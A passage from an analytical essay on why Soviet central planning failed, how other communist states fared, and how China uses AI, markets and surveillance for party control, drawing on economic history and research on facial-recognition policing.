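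Monitoring was probably the method whose cost mattered most. The state had auditors and police, and the Communist Party had an organisation in every workplace to check what managers reported. *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison, 2002) uses party membership as a rough measure of this hidden cost. Membership rose from 3 per cent of adults in the mid-1930s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s, while the share of public employees officially working in administration stayed at about 2 per cent. The measure is imperfect because many people joined to help their careers.

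Harrison dates the best period for central monitoring to about 1870–1970. It ended as economies moved towards services and more varied goods. Services grew from a sixth of Soviet employment before the war to a third in the 1980s. Harrison also suggests that Soviet industry may have stayed with mass production, when Western firms were moving to more flexible methods, because flexible production was harder to watch. AI would plausibly greatly reduce the work of monitoring flexible production, since software can follow each item in a small batch almost as easily as a long run of identical ones. It would save less work in services.

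Persuasion and promotion made people want to obey. Schools and newspapers taught loyalty, with some success. Harrison cites surveys from the Gorbachev years in which most people still supported state ownership of heavy industry and guaranteed jobs. Loyal officials could hope for promotion, but there were always more candidates than vacancies. Stalin created vacancies by purging officials and splitting ministries, and boasted in 1939 that the splits had allowed him to promote "hundreds and thousands of new people". His successors gave officials more secure jobs, which left fewer openings for those below them.

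AI could make propaganda cheaper to produce, but it would probably weaken a ruling party's ability to win loyalty through promotion. A party that replaces officials with software has fewer posts to offer. Ambitious young people would then have to look for advancement elsewhere, perhaps among the party's opponents.

A state that uses rewards has to pay them every time people comply, but it has to carry out a threat only when the threat fails. Threats often failed, and punishment was then expensive. The Gulag, the network of forced-labour camps, employed hundreds of thousands of guards and also wasted prisoners' skills. Suppose that anyone in a camp produces 6 units a year. The economy then loses 4 units a year by imprisoning a labourer who would produce 10 if free, and 24 by imprisoning an engineer who would produce 30. Mass imprisonment therefore became more wasteful as the population became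 better educated.

The Gulag's own administrators considered it a failure, and its chief pushed to dismantle it soon after Stalin's death. *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (Gregory and Harrison, 2004) argues that economic results improved after Stalin's heirs relied less on forced labour, though other changes after 1953 may have caused the improvement. Still, the camps seem to have shrunk partly because they were unprofitable. AI could weaken this economic restraint on imprisonment, because the state loses less by locking up an engineer if software can do her work.

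The state also made unauthorised private trade a crime. People kept trading, but because courts would not enforce their deals, most were small and between friends. The authorities often ignored managers who traded illegally to fulfil the plan, and punished those who enriched themselves more harshly. It was hard to tell the two apart, because a corrupt manager would claim to have acted for the plan. AI could make illegal payments easier to find, but it would be less help in deciding which ones to tolerate.

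Secrecy also made illegal trade harder, since buyers and sellers could not easily find out what others had. Gregory and Harrison report that between 1930 and 1941 the government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, over 5,000 of which were known to only a handful of people. Rules on secrecy were themselves secret, which made them hard to enforce. The main drawback was that officials allocated goods without knowing the wider situation, and their superiors planned without the details.

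A central AI system could reduce the harm that secrecy does to planning. It could use every ministry's data to draw up a plan and give each official only the information needed for his part. Under Stalin, officials could not use information that was too secret to share. But putting so much information in one place would make a single leak or break-in far more damaging.

Defence spending also had a domestic purpose. Harrison argues that Stalin feared foreign enemies most when they might combine with enemies at home. A strong army made it less likely that a foreign power could reward a Soviet official for changing sides, and good pay gave soldiers and arms workers more to lose. Easterly and Fischer find tentative evidence that the defence burden contributed modestly to the economic decline. Autonomous weapons that use AI could reduce the number of soldiers a country needs, but if its rivals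 buy them too, it may have to spend just as much to stay equally safe.

### The soft budget constraint

Harrison explains the soft budget constraint partly as a by-product of monitoring, and nobody designed it as a method of control. Ministries paid for projects in instalments so they could check progress before paying more, but after the first payment the government often had a good reason to make the next one.

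Suppose a plant costs 60 this year and 60 next year and will be worth 90 when finished. A government that knew this at the start would not build it. But once the government has spent the first 60, spending another 60 gets it a plant worth 90, so it continues. A manager who wants the plant therefore has an incentive to understate the cost at first. In the crisis years of 1931–32 and 1936–37, more than 15 per cent of Soviet investment added to the stock of unfinished construction.

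The same leniency kept loss-making firms open, but managers had to lobby for their subsidies, and the leadership was much stricter about foreign currency than about roubles.

AI could help with part of this problem, because a good forecast would identify a bad plant before the government makes the first payment. The forecast would not help once building has started, because paying the second 60 is then the sensible choice. It also would not help much if the plant employs half a town and the party fears the consequences of closing it. The government could program the system to refuse further money, but a leader with the power to change the program could reverse that decision.

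### The reform of 1932 and its successors

The first serious attempt to reform the system came when it was a few years old. By 1931, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran Soviet industry, wanted factories to buy supplies from one another under contract without detailed plans. A factory that broke its contract would not be paid, and its manager would have "a very hard think about how to pay" wages. Some of his officials went further and proposed freer prices and repayable loans for investment.

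At the end of 1932, Ordzhonikidze suddenly cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries in 1933. Gregory and Harrison describe the panic that followed. Suppliers could face criminal charges for refusing an order but had no instructions on which orders to fill first. Buyers, free of their old limits, asked for far more than they needed and placed only a fraction of their orders. In the spring of 1933, the Politburo had the most radical reformers dismissed.

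In a market, the excess orders would have raised prices until some buyers gave up. Ordzhonikidze had removed the plan without putting prices in its place, and his buyers were spending money that the state would probably replace. The failure seemed to prove Stalin and Molotov right, since they had never liked the idea. Their investment targets were also so high that a system of voluntary contracts might not have met them.

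Later reforms had a similar problem. When managers gained more freedom, they often used it to seek subsidies and easier targets, so ministries took the freedom back. Managers who expected this had no reason to reveal savings that a ministry could confiscate. Gregory and Harrison conclude that partly reforming the system worked no better than leaving it alone, and perhaps worse.

Hungary went further than most, abolishing compulsory output targets for firms in 1968 and telling them to pursue profit. But the state still influenced prices, taxes, credit and the choice of managers, so a firm could often raise its profit more by lobbying an official than by pleasing a customer. In a passage that Harrison quotes, Kornai called Hungary in the 1980s "a bargaining society, and the main direction is vertical". Firms had gone from bargaining over the plan to bargaining over taxes and subsidies.

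On this evidence, if a state used AI to set prices but continued to rescue favoured firms, firms would probably lobby over the data the AI used and the objective it was given, instead of over their output targets.

### Why rulers block reforms that would make a country richer

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a more general explanation in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). If rulers stood to lose only money from a reform, the winners could compensate them out of the extra output. But rulers may also lose power, and without it they cannot make anyone keep a promise to pay them.

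Suppose an elite receives 40 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year. It can expect to last about 20 years and receive 800 in total. A reform would raise its income to 60 a year but also raise the annual chance of losing power to 20 per cent, so it could expect to last only five years and receive 300. The elite would block the reform even though it would make the whole country, including the elite, richer at first.

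Acemoglu and Robinson predict that rulers are most likely to block progress when they face moderate competition for power, because they can then stop a reform and also have reason to fear it. Rulers who face strong competition may have to accept progress to survive, and those who feel completely secure have little to fear from it. Foreign threats can make rulers more willing to modernise, because a backward country may lose a war.

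The theory fits the Soviet Union only partly. Stalin seems to have rejected the 1932 reform because he disliked markets and wanted more investment than they would have delivered, and there is little sign that he thought the reform threatened his position. Later leaders had more reason to fear reform, since Gorbachev's reforms ended with the party losing power. The theory suggests that if AI made a ruling party feel safer, the party might allow some economic reforms it would otherwise block. The population could then become richer but have less chance of removing its rulers.

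### OGAS and the ministries

Soviet computer scientists proposed an alternative to market reform. In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, suggested that the army's computer centres should also serve the civilian economy. The army rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed a computing institute in Kyiv, then took up a larger version of the plan, known as OGAS after the Russian initials of a national automated system for managing the economy.

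Glushkov's design of the early 1960s had one main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones. Factories would enter data on site, and planners could see it without waiting for reports to pass up through the ministries. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), traces how the project lost support over the next two decades.

The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each wanted to control whatever network the country built. Economists who favoured giving managers profit incentives promised the government quicker results for very little money. Industrial ministries had their own reason to object, because if central planners could see a factory's stocks directly, the ministry in charge of it could no longer hide reserves or negotiate an easier target.

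On 1 October 1970 the Politburo considered Glushkov's plan for a national computer network. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something more modest and praised poultry farms near Minsk that used computers to control lights and music so that hens would lay more eggs. The Politburo approved separate computer systems for factories and ministries but not the national network. Ministries then built hundreds of these systems, many of which could not exchange data. Much of what we know about the meeting comes from Glushkov, who was not a neutral source, but the separate systems built later fit his account.

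Computing was also an obstacle. Soviet computers were scarce and unreliable, telephone lines were poor, and Glushkov expected OGAS to be harder than the space and nuclear programmes. But the Soviet military had built long-distance computer networks for air defence, which suggests that the leadership could have built at least a smaller civilian network if it had wanted one enough. Rivalry between ministries therefore seems the better explanation for why OGAS was never built. OGAS might not have saved the economy anyway, because factory managers would have typed in the same false figures they had previously sent on paper.

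A modern government doesn't have this trouble with hardware, so the rivalry between ministries matters more. Ministries still have reasons to keep their data to themselves, and AI makes those data more valuable. Zhejiang province linked its departments' databases to catch dishonest officials, but senior leaders may find it harder to agree on a single system that divides the budget.

Chile tried a smaller project under its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. From 1971 to 1973, the British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team worked on Cybersyn, which used telex machines to send production data from state firms to a computer in Santiago. Software checked the data for unusual changes, such as a sudden fall in a factory's output. Beer wanted each factory to have time to solve its own problem before the system alerted anyone higher up. This was meant to protect some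 local independence, although OGAS would have used the same kind of equipment to inform Moscow.

Cybersyn was never finished. The historian Eden Medina, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes how its telex network still helped the government keep supplies moving when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. But factories often sent their data late, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether such a system could run an economy. Chile's managers had more to gain from cooperation than Soviet ministries did, but the government did not control the army that overthrew it.

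### The strikes of 1989

By the 1980s the Soviet economy was growing slowly, but slow growth does not usually destroy a state. Harrison explains the collapse in terms of a bluff, in which a ruler threatens to break strikes but would give in if workers went ahead. Suppose a ruler gains 10 a year by monitoring workers and making them work hard instead of leaving them alone. If they went on strike and breaking the strike would cost him 150, he would compare that cost with the future gain. If income is worth nine-tenths as much to him for each year he has to wait, a gain of 10 every year from next year onwards is worth only 90 today, so he would give in.

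If monitoring were cheaper and brought the ruler 30 a year, the future gain would be worth 270 and he would break the strike. A regime can therefore keep going within a range of costs as long as nobody tests it. Secrecy helps, because workers cannot tell how close the ruler is to giving up. So does a reputation for brutality, which Stalin built deliberately and left to his successors.

In Harrison's account, decades of reforms and reversals slowly weakened this reputation. As late as 1983, Yuri Andropov's government could still restore discipline by punishing absence and idleness more strictly, and people worked harder for a few years. Gorbachev then relaxed controls. In the summer of 1989, miners and other workers struck on a scale the country had not seen for generations, and the government gave them concessions instead of punishing them. Output, which had grown until then, began to collapse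 in 1990, and real incomes fell by a third in four years.

Other explanations fit this timing less well. Corruption and disappointed consumers can explain a poor economy, but both had existed for decades. Budget deficits widened after 1985 and left people with more money than goods to spend it on. This made matters worse but did not make production fall at once. If the break-up of trade between the republics had been the main cause, the smaller republics should have suffered much more than Russia, but Harrison finds only weak evidence that they did.

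The economist Peter Boettke, reviewing Gregory's book for the Independent Institute, argues that planning was unworkable from the start and that only coercion held the system together. This is compatible with Harrison's account of why the system ended when coercion weakened, but "unworkable" is a strong word for a system that lasted so long. At the other extreme, the economist Vladimir Kontorovich blames the collapse on a few disastrous decisions by a few people and thinks the system might have survived under a more cautious leader.

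Harrison's version combines the two explanations, with rising monitoring costs making the system fragile and Gorbachev's choices exposing that fragility. It is persuasive about the order of events, but Harrison infers the rise in monitoring costs from indirect signs. The strikes also happened alongside freer elections, open criticism in the press and national movements in several republics, any of which might have convinced people that the government would no longer use force.

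AI could change this calculation. Cheaper monitoring would make control more profitable to the ruler, so he would have less need to bluff. Strikes could also lose force. The Soviet miners had power because the country needed coal and nobody else could dig it, but if machines could keep the mines running, a strike would do the ruler less harm.

### When the party survives and the plan does not

A ruling party can outlast its plan, and it can also fall whether it keeps the plan or not:

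| Country | Central planning | Ruling party |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Broke down in 1990–91 | Lost power in 1991 |
| Hungary | Gave up compulsory targets in 1968 | Lost power in 1990 |
| Romania | Kept strict planning until the end | Fell in December 1989 |
| China | Gave up most of it between the late 1970s and the 1990s | Kept power |
| Vietnam | Gave up most of it after 1986 | Kept power |
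| North Korea | Kept it officially, while markets took over much of the supply of food | Kept power |
| Cuba | Kept much of it, with some private business | Still in power three decades after losing Soviet aid |

Hungary and Romania managed their economies very differently, but their ruling parties fell within months of each other. Eastern Europe's ruling parties had relied on the Soviet army, which crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not do so again, and no improvement in planning or markets could replace their support.

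China's leaders began to give up central planning while they still had firm control of the army and the party. In industry they used a dual-track system. Suppose a steelworks has to deliver 100 tonnes to the state at 50 yuan a tonne and may sell anything above that on the market for 80. The manager has an incentive to produce more, and the customers who relied on cheap steel still get their 100 tonnes. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland call this "reform without losers" in a paper of that name (2000). The system avoids much of the resistance that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, because officials and firms that benefit from the plan keep what they have.

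The method depends on the state's ability to enforce the old quota. Otherwise the steelworks would sell all its output at 80 and its official customers would get nothing. Soviet managers had more opportunity to do this in the late 1980s, when the government was losing its authority over them. China could also gain a great deal by letting farm workers move to better-paid work, because about 70 per cent of its workers were still in farming in 1978. The Soviet Union had already used up this advantage.

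China's leaders reformed the economy without losing their reputation for using force. In June 1989 they sent the army against protesters in Beijing, killing hundreds of people or more. A few weeks later, the Soviet government gave in to striking miners. Vietnam's Communist Party also freed most prices and let families farm for themselves without allowing other parties to compete.

North Korea and Cuba show that a party can also survive economic failure. Both countries lost Soviet support around 1991. Cuba's output fell by about a third in a few years, and its government responded by allowing dollars, farmers' markets and some self-employment. In North Korea the state ration system broke down during a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and many others survived by trading in illegal or barely tolerated markets. When the government tried to curb the traders in 2009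 by replacing the currency and wiping out much of their savings, widespread anger forced it to retreat. The ruling family kept control of the army and police throughout.

Seven countries are too few to establish a general rule, and they differed in wealth, geography and foreign support. But in all of them, the party's fate seems to have depended more on who controlled the army, and whether it would shoot, than on how the state allocated goods. A party that wants AI mainly to stay in power would therefore have little reason to restore Soviet-style central planning. China and Vietnam grew much faster after giving up most central planning, and that growth funded the police and the army and raised living standards, which helped keep their parties in power.

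## Party control, markets and AI in China

China's government shows little interest in rebuilding the central planning it gave up by the 1990s. *The intelligent economy* (2026), an article in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, opens with smart cars, factory robots, driverless mining trucks and a Chinese language model that attracts developers from around the world. These are all examples of AI working inside firms rather than deciding what firms should make. Some Chinese economists want AI to do much more of the planning, but this is not policy.

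### How the party controls firms

The party's most obvious means of controlling the economy is ownership. The central government supervises about 100 large state groups in fields such as oil, electricity and telecoms, and the party chooses who runs the most important ones. Private firms produce more than 60 per cent of China's output, by the official estimate, but the party owns many of the suppliers they cannot do without.

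The state also controls the largest banks. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo reports that small and medium-sized technology firms had 3.63 trillion yuan in outstanding loans at the end of 2025, and that in early 2026 some major banks were aiming to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. That would be fast growth from a small base, since Chinese banks' total yuan lending exceeds 250 trillion.

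Government investment funds, known as guidance funds, buy stakes in companies and try to attract private money as well. The research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,178 of them at the end of 2024, with a combined target of about 12.8 trillion yuan. Investors had committed only 7.7 trillion, so the targets overstate how much the funds can spend. The central government's third chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and a national AI fund set up in 2025 has about 60 billion.

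The state holds a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share, in some internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. That director cannot outvote the other two but sees the company's plans. The rights attached to a golden share can also include a say over content. There is no official count of these stakes.

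A company with at least three party members is supposed to have a party organisation. In state firms, the organisation's committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private firms, the organisation's role is usually weaker and varies a lot. The party reported that 1.88 million private firms, or 73 per cent of the total, had party organisations in 2017. That total must leave out most small companies, because China had more than 20 million registered private firms.

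Every business also has an identification number under which government agencies file its licences, tax arrears, court judgments and penalties. By 2025 the national platform for these credit records covered about 180 million businesses, including self-employed people. The national system consists mainly of records and blacklists, although foreign accounts often describe a single score for each company. A blacklisted firm can lose access to public contracts and subsidies, and banks may refuse to lend to it.

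The newest means of control is the registry of algorithms. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and since 2023 they have needed official clearance for generative AI services offered to the public. Regulators had cleared more than 600 such services by November 2025. These requirements let regulators delay or block a product, but not operate the company's software.

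The leadership could use several of these levers at once against a firm that displeased it, though different agencies control them. Connecting the records would make it easier to coordinate a punishment and to catch fraud. The credit platform already does some of this without much AI.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan asks for

China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in the DigiChina forum. He notes that it also includes a separate action plan, "AI+", for spreading AI through the economy. None of the forum's specialists describes any provision for AI to set prices or production targets. Triolo says that five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago.

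The plan comes closest to central allocation in how it handles computing power. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and local governments have wasted some of them by building data centres where there was little demand or not enough electricity. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, explains that the plan tries to use the existing chips better. A national network would send computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity, and Beijing would have more say over where new centres go.

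Sending jobs to idle machines makes everyone better off. But when all the machines are busy, someone has to set a rule for whose job waits, and whoever writes it will have some power over every company that depends on the network. The plan also encourages organisations to rent computing from large providers such as Alibaba and Huawei instead of running their own machines. By one estimate, about 28 per cent of Chinese computing use is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Renting is more efficient, but it also means officials would need to pressure fewer companies to cut someone off.

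Government purchasing gives firms a strong reason to follow the plan voluntarily. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. Against a foreign server priced at 100, a Chinese one would win at any price below 125. At 120, for example, it would count as 96, although the buyer would still pay 120. The discount works like the political weight that moved electricity to a less productive plant in the earlier example, except that the government has announced this one.

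Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Charles Sun of Yale notes that the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers had in effect come to require it. He concludes that the state makes its preferred choice the cheapest rather than telling firms which models to build.

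The plan also calls for a national market for data and for opening more data from state-funded research to companies. It does not specify who will decide which companies get the data and how much, a question that Ben Murphy of Georgetown University raises. If officials decide case by case, the data could become another scarce good for them to hand out, as Molotov did with cars.

In other respects the plan gives firms more freedom. It devotes a chapter to the role of companies in innovation, and leading firms on state-funded projects are to get more say over their technical methods, partners and spending. According to Murphy, this is because Chinese discoveries often come from state universities and institutes whose researchers have little idea what customers would buy. So in this area, at least, the planners seem to accept part of Hayek's argument.

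### The Chinese argument over AI and planning

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, started the recent debate in November 2016 by predicting that planning would play a growing role over the next 30 years, because big data would reveal market forces that had been invisible. He later said he did not mean Soviet planning. Zhang Weiying, an economist at Peking University, replied that entrepreneurs rely on judgement and imagination, which are not found in records of past sales. Other Chinese economists objected that planners had lacked incentives as well as information.

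In *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (2017), Wang and Li proposed a "plan-oriented market economy", in which platform data would guide planning while markets continued to operate. The legal scholar Feng Xiang argued in the Washington Post in 2018 that AI could finally make a planned economy work, provided that society rather than private owners received the gains.

The early debate left out the power of officials who control permits. Ma's companies, Alibaba and the financial firm Ant Group, held some of the best data on Chinese consumers, but this did not protect him from that power. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, and he largely disappeared from public view for about three months.

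The Economist returned to the subject in August 2026. Nikolaev (2026), in a Russian summary for the news site Vesti, reports that some Chinese economists, including people with links to state planning, believe AI can fix the failures of Gosplan. They expect it to process enough data to match supply with demand and to meet everyone's basic needs even if many people lose their jobs. Nikolaev names none of these economists, so the summary is weak evidence of how many hold this view or how much influence they have. The only economist named is Acemoglu, who repeats his warning about concentrated power.

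Some of the enthusiasm comes from Marxists. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026), the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis describes conversations with a small group who start from Marx's theory that only human labour creates economic value. They argue that if robots make nearly everything, goods need almost no labour and their exchange value collapses, though they are just as useful. Private capitalists would then have no profits to pursue, but a state that puts long-term goals first could keep automating and distribute the goods cheaply.

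This argument leaves out the allocation problem. Even in a factory with no workers, robots need electricity, chips, land and minerals, and someone has to decide who gets them. The Marxists expect the state to wither away once goods are abundant. Varoufakis doubts that the state would do so willingly, and asks whether a "parasitic elite" might use AI to enrich itself instead.

Other economists in China still doubt that planning is the solution. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, published by a centre at Beijing's Central University of Finance and Economics, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning. But Zou thinks such planning works best inside a competitive market, and that AI should help many people make discoveries separately. Farquharson (2026), in *Zhou Tianyong*, reports that Zhou, a former deputy director of research at the Central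 Party School, has linked slow growth and excess capacity to official controls and too little use of markets. Notably, someone who held that post can still publish this view.

Much of the Chinese discussion is about sharing the gains from AI rather than planning production. Xi Chunying (2026), in an essay for the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that AI breaks the link between growth and wages, and considers public investment funds, shares for every citizen and a new kind of basic income. These measures could spread wealth without changing who decides what firms produce. They could also make households more dependent on the state, unless people had a legal right to the payments that officials could not take away.

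### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI helps the party keep control comes from policing. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Chinese government and the country's facial-recognition industry strengthen each other. They asked whether police purchases of the technology reduce unrest, and whether firms that win the contracts then develop more products.

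Beraja and colleagues took their data on unrest from a global database of news reports, which recorded 9,267 local events in China from 2014 to 2020. These include protests, public demands and threats, for example to start a boycott. They also matched 7,837 facial-recognition firms to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They used official software registrations to identify what each firm had developed.

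Beraja and colleagues first tested whether police buy more after unrest, following each prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), or about 18 events, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

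Something else, such as a local building boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict unrest. When protests are breaking out across China, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether people protest there, but it is unlikely to change the police's software budget directly. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, then looked only at the unrest that these predicted. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, and controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference.

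Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new hires had desk jobs. This suggests the technology partly replaced patrol officers, although police still needed people to study the results.

The next step was to find out whether the purchases worked. Comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading, since police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly places reacted to weather that usually brings people out. The estimates, converted from standard deviations into events, are:

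| Police technology in the prefecture | Extra events when the weather favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Average amount | About 17 |
| One standard deviation more AI | About 13 |
| One standard deviation more AI and cameras combined | About 6 |

Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. This makes it less likely that the police figures only reflect richer or better-run cities. But the estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and two of its four versions are only borderline statistically significant. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, perhaps because police bought both where tension was already growing. The results are therefore better evidence that the technology dampens sudden outbreaks than that it makes a region calmer overall.

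Beraja and colleagues then looked at firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-average unrest. Within two years these firms had developed about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. About five were for commercial customers and three or four for government. Police contracts gave firms money and, often, access to large amounts of data, which they could use to develop other products.

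Winners of police contracts might have had better political connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms that won other government contracts in equally tense places. The police contractors still produced about ten more products. The difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant when the comparison controlled for firm and contract size, though it was significant in the version of the analysis based on weather. Part of the benefit may therefore come from winning a large contract, whoever the customer is.

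Contract winners also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting AI. This estimate rests on very few firms, since only about 1 per cent of the winners exported. It also gives extra weight to companies with many subsidiaries. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer, and some may have benefited from their neighbours' success. But the study covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether police demand drew talent away from other fields, such as medical AI.

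Together, the results point to a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI makes the next outbreak smaller, and the contracts help firms build better products for the police and everyone else. But if AI reduces unrest, it also removes one reason to buy more. The extra purchases were largest in the quarter after an outbreak and then faded. For the loop to continue, police would have to keep buying out of caution or to deal with ordinary crime, which they may well do.

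The study by Beraja and colleagues is evidence against the belief that a dictatorship must choose between control and innovation. China's government got both by being a demanding customer, without having to plan the industry. But the researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Their data also end before the November 2022 protests against covid restrictions, which spread to many cities despite the surveillance cameras.

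### What political connections cost

Credit is a less encouraging example of the party's economic management. In *Political connections, financing and firm performance*, Li, Meng, Wang and Zhou (2008) found that private entrepreneurs who belonged to the party got loans from state institutions more easily than non-members with similar backgrounds. Membership affected a firm's performance more in regions with weaker markets and courts.

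State firms have an even greater advantage. Cong, Gao, Ponticelli and Yang (2019), in *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, studied the lending boom that China's government launched after the 2008 financial crisis. The new credit went disproportionately to state-owned firms and to firms that got less output from their capital. Before the boom, credit had been moving towards more productive private firms.

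If a bank lends 100 to a politically connected firm that earns 5 a year from it, and refuses an unconnected firm that would have earned 15, the country loses 10 a year, even if the connected firm always repays. Default rates therefore leave out much of the loss. Using unusually detailed bank records from Pakistan, Khwaja and Mian (2005) found that connected firms borrowed 45 per cent more than others and defaulted 50 per cent more often.

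Estimates of how much productivity China loses through poorly distributed labour and capital vary widely because they cover different distortions. Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated that China's factories could have been 30 to 50 per cent more productive if labour and capital had been as well distributed as in the United States. Their estimate includes every kind of distortion, as well as errors in the data, and the figures are about 20 years old. A 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund covered only industrial policy, such as subsidies and cheap land, and estimated the productivity loss at about 1.2 per cent. Neither estimate separates the effect of political favouritism from other causes.

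Connections can also help good firms get round bad rules. Bai, Hsieh and Song (2020), in *Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics*, argue that formal rules in China would block many private businesses, so local officials make exceptions for the ones they favour. Because cities compete, officials have a reason to choose firms that will grow. If that's right, an automated system that applied the official rules strictly could do more harm than the favouritism it removed, unless someone improved the rules first.

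### Whether AI makes the party safer

The policing evidence supports the view that AI strengthens the party. In August 2026, The Economist (2026) argued the opposite in "Why AI is a risk to Communist China". The article's main concern is jobs, according to a Swedish summary, *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026). About 15 per cent of young Chinese workers are already unemployed, and more than 300 million people work in the gig economy. Freight companies are using AI to operate with fewer drivers, and the authorities have told local governments and state firms to put thousands of robots to work by the end of 2026.

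China's workforce is shrinking, so some automation would only fill vacant jobs. The danger arises if AI removes jobs faster than workers retire. An authoritarian government can push through changes quickly, but it relies on social stability for its legitimacy, and angry workers cannot vote it out. Chinese economists have discussed taxing AI companies and paying a basic income, but Xi Jinping, China's leader, has opposed generous welfare.

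The government seems to take the risk seriously. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local authorities to be careful about how widely and quickly they introduce AI in industries that employ many people. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says that such a clear instruction to slow down is new, though the government still wants AI to spread. The order amounts to a constraint on the economy's objective, much like the guaranteed supplies that Stalin gave industrial workers. Its shadow price is the output that firms give up by keeping people they could replace.

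Waiting may be expensive for firms with thin profits, and each has an incentive to let other firms wait instead. Many of the economists Farquharson surveys fear a spiral in which workers who lose their jobs spend less, sales fall, and firms cut costs by replacing more workers. The usual remedies are retraining and better social security, but there is not enough money for either, and one economist warns that social security reform could take 10 to 20 years. The government promotes new jobs such as labelling data for AI models, but some people who have tried them complain online of low pay and repetitive work.

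Job losses would threaten the party only if they led to organised protest, which police AI is meant to prevent. Unemployed workers also have less leverage than strikers because they have no work to withdraw. But if police officers and soldiers had unemployed relatives, the leadership could be less sure that they would obey. China has not yet had mass unemployment caused by AI, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

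Private companies are another possible threat. The plan's push towards large cloud providers means that more of the state will run on machines that firms such as Alibaba own and understand better than officials do. Ma's treatment suggests that the party can easily discipline an individual owner, but replacing thousands of engineers during a dispute would be harder. Even a successful crackdown does some damage. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the DigiChina forum, notes that sudden changes in regulation can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

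### Competition among firms and cities

Much of China's progress in AI came from firms competing with each other, although it could look like a success for state planning. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, reports that Chinese developers responded to the chip shortage with innovations of their own. Sun sees DeepSeek's decision to give away its models as a commercial bet that also happened to suit the government. If computing power is scarce, a company may do better by competing on efficiency than on size.

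Nicholas Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026) describes an earlier example. China's first private computer company, founded in 1984, quickly overtook state-led efforts to develop software for typing Chinese characters, but its first customers were government ministries and large state firms. The state contributed much more as a buyer than as an inventor, as it later did in facial recognition.

China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University says this growth far exceeded the previous five-year plan. Chinese factories can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, roughly three times what the country installs. Wallace thinks the new plan is still too cautious about replacing coal, partly because it is politically hard to lay off miners and close companies that pay local taxes.

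Chinese cities also compete. More than 20 now have robotaxis, while six US cities allow commercial services. Zhang credits a political system that can quickly coordinate new laws, permits and local trials once leaders decide that a technology matters. So central direction helped, but officials learned what worked from the local trials. Local competition can also be wasteful. Stanford FSI's *The Economist Quotes Jean Oi on China's Economic Paradox* describes indebted local governments that use "AI parks" and tax breaks to attract technology firms, with mixed results.

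Competition therefore explains China's results better than central allocation does, although the state decides much of what firms compete for. Competition is less useful if the state rewards firms for pursuing the same technologies. A market normally protects a country from a bad technical choice, because some firms will have chosen differently. Sun worries that the AI technologies China's subsidies favour may turn out to be unsound, and that most of the industry could have been built around them by then.

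## Whether planning by AI could be held to account

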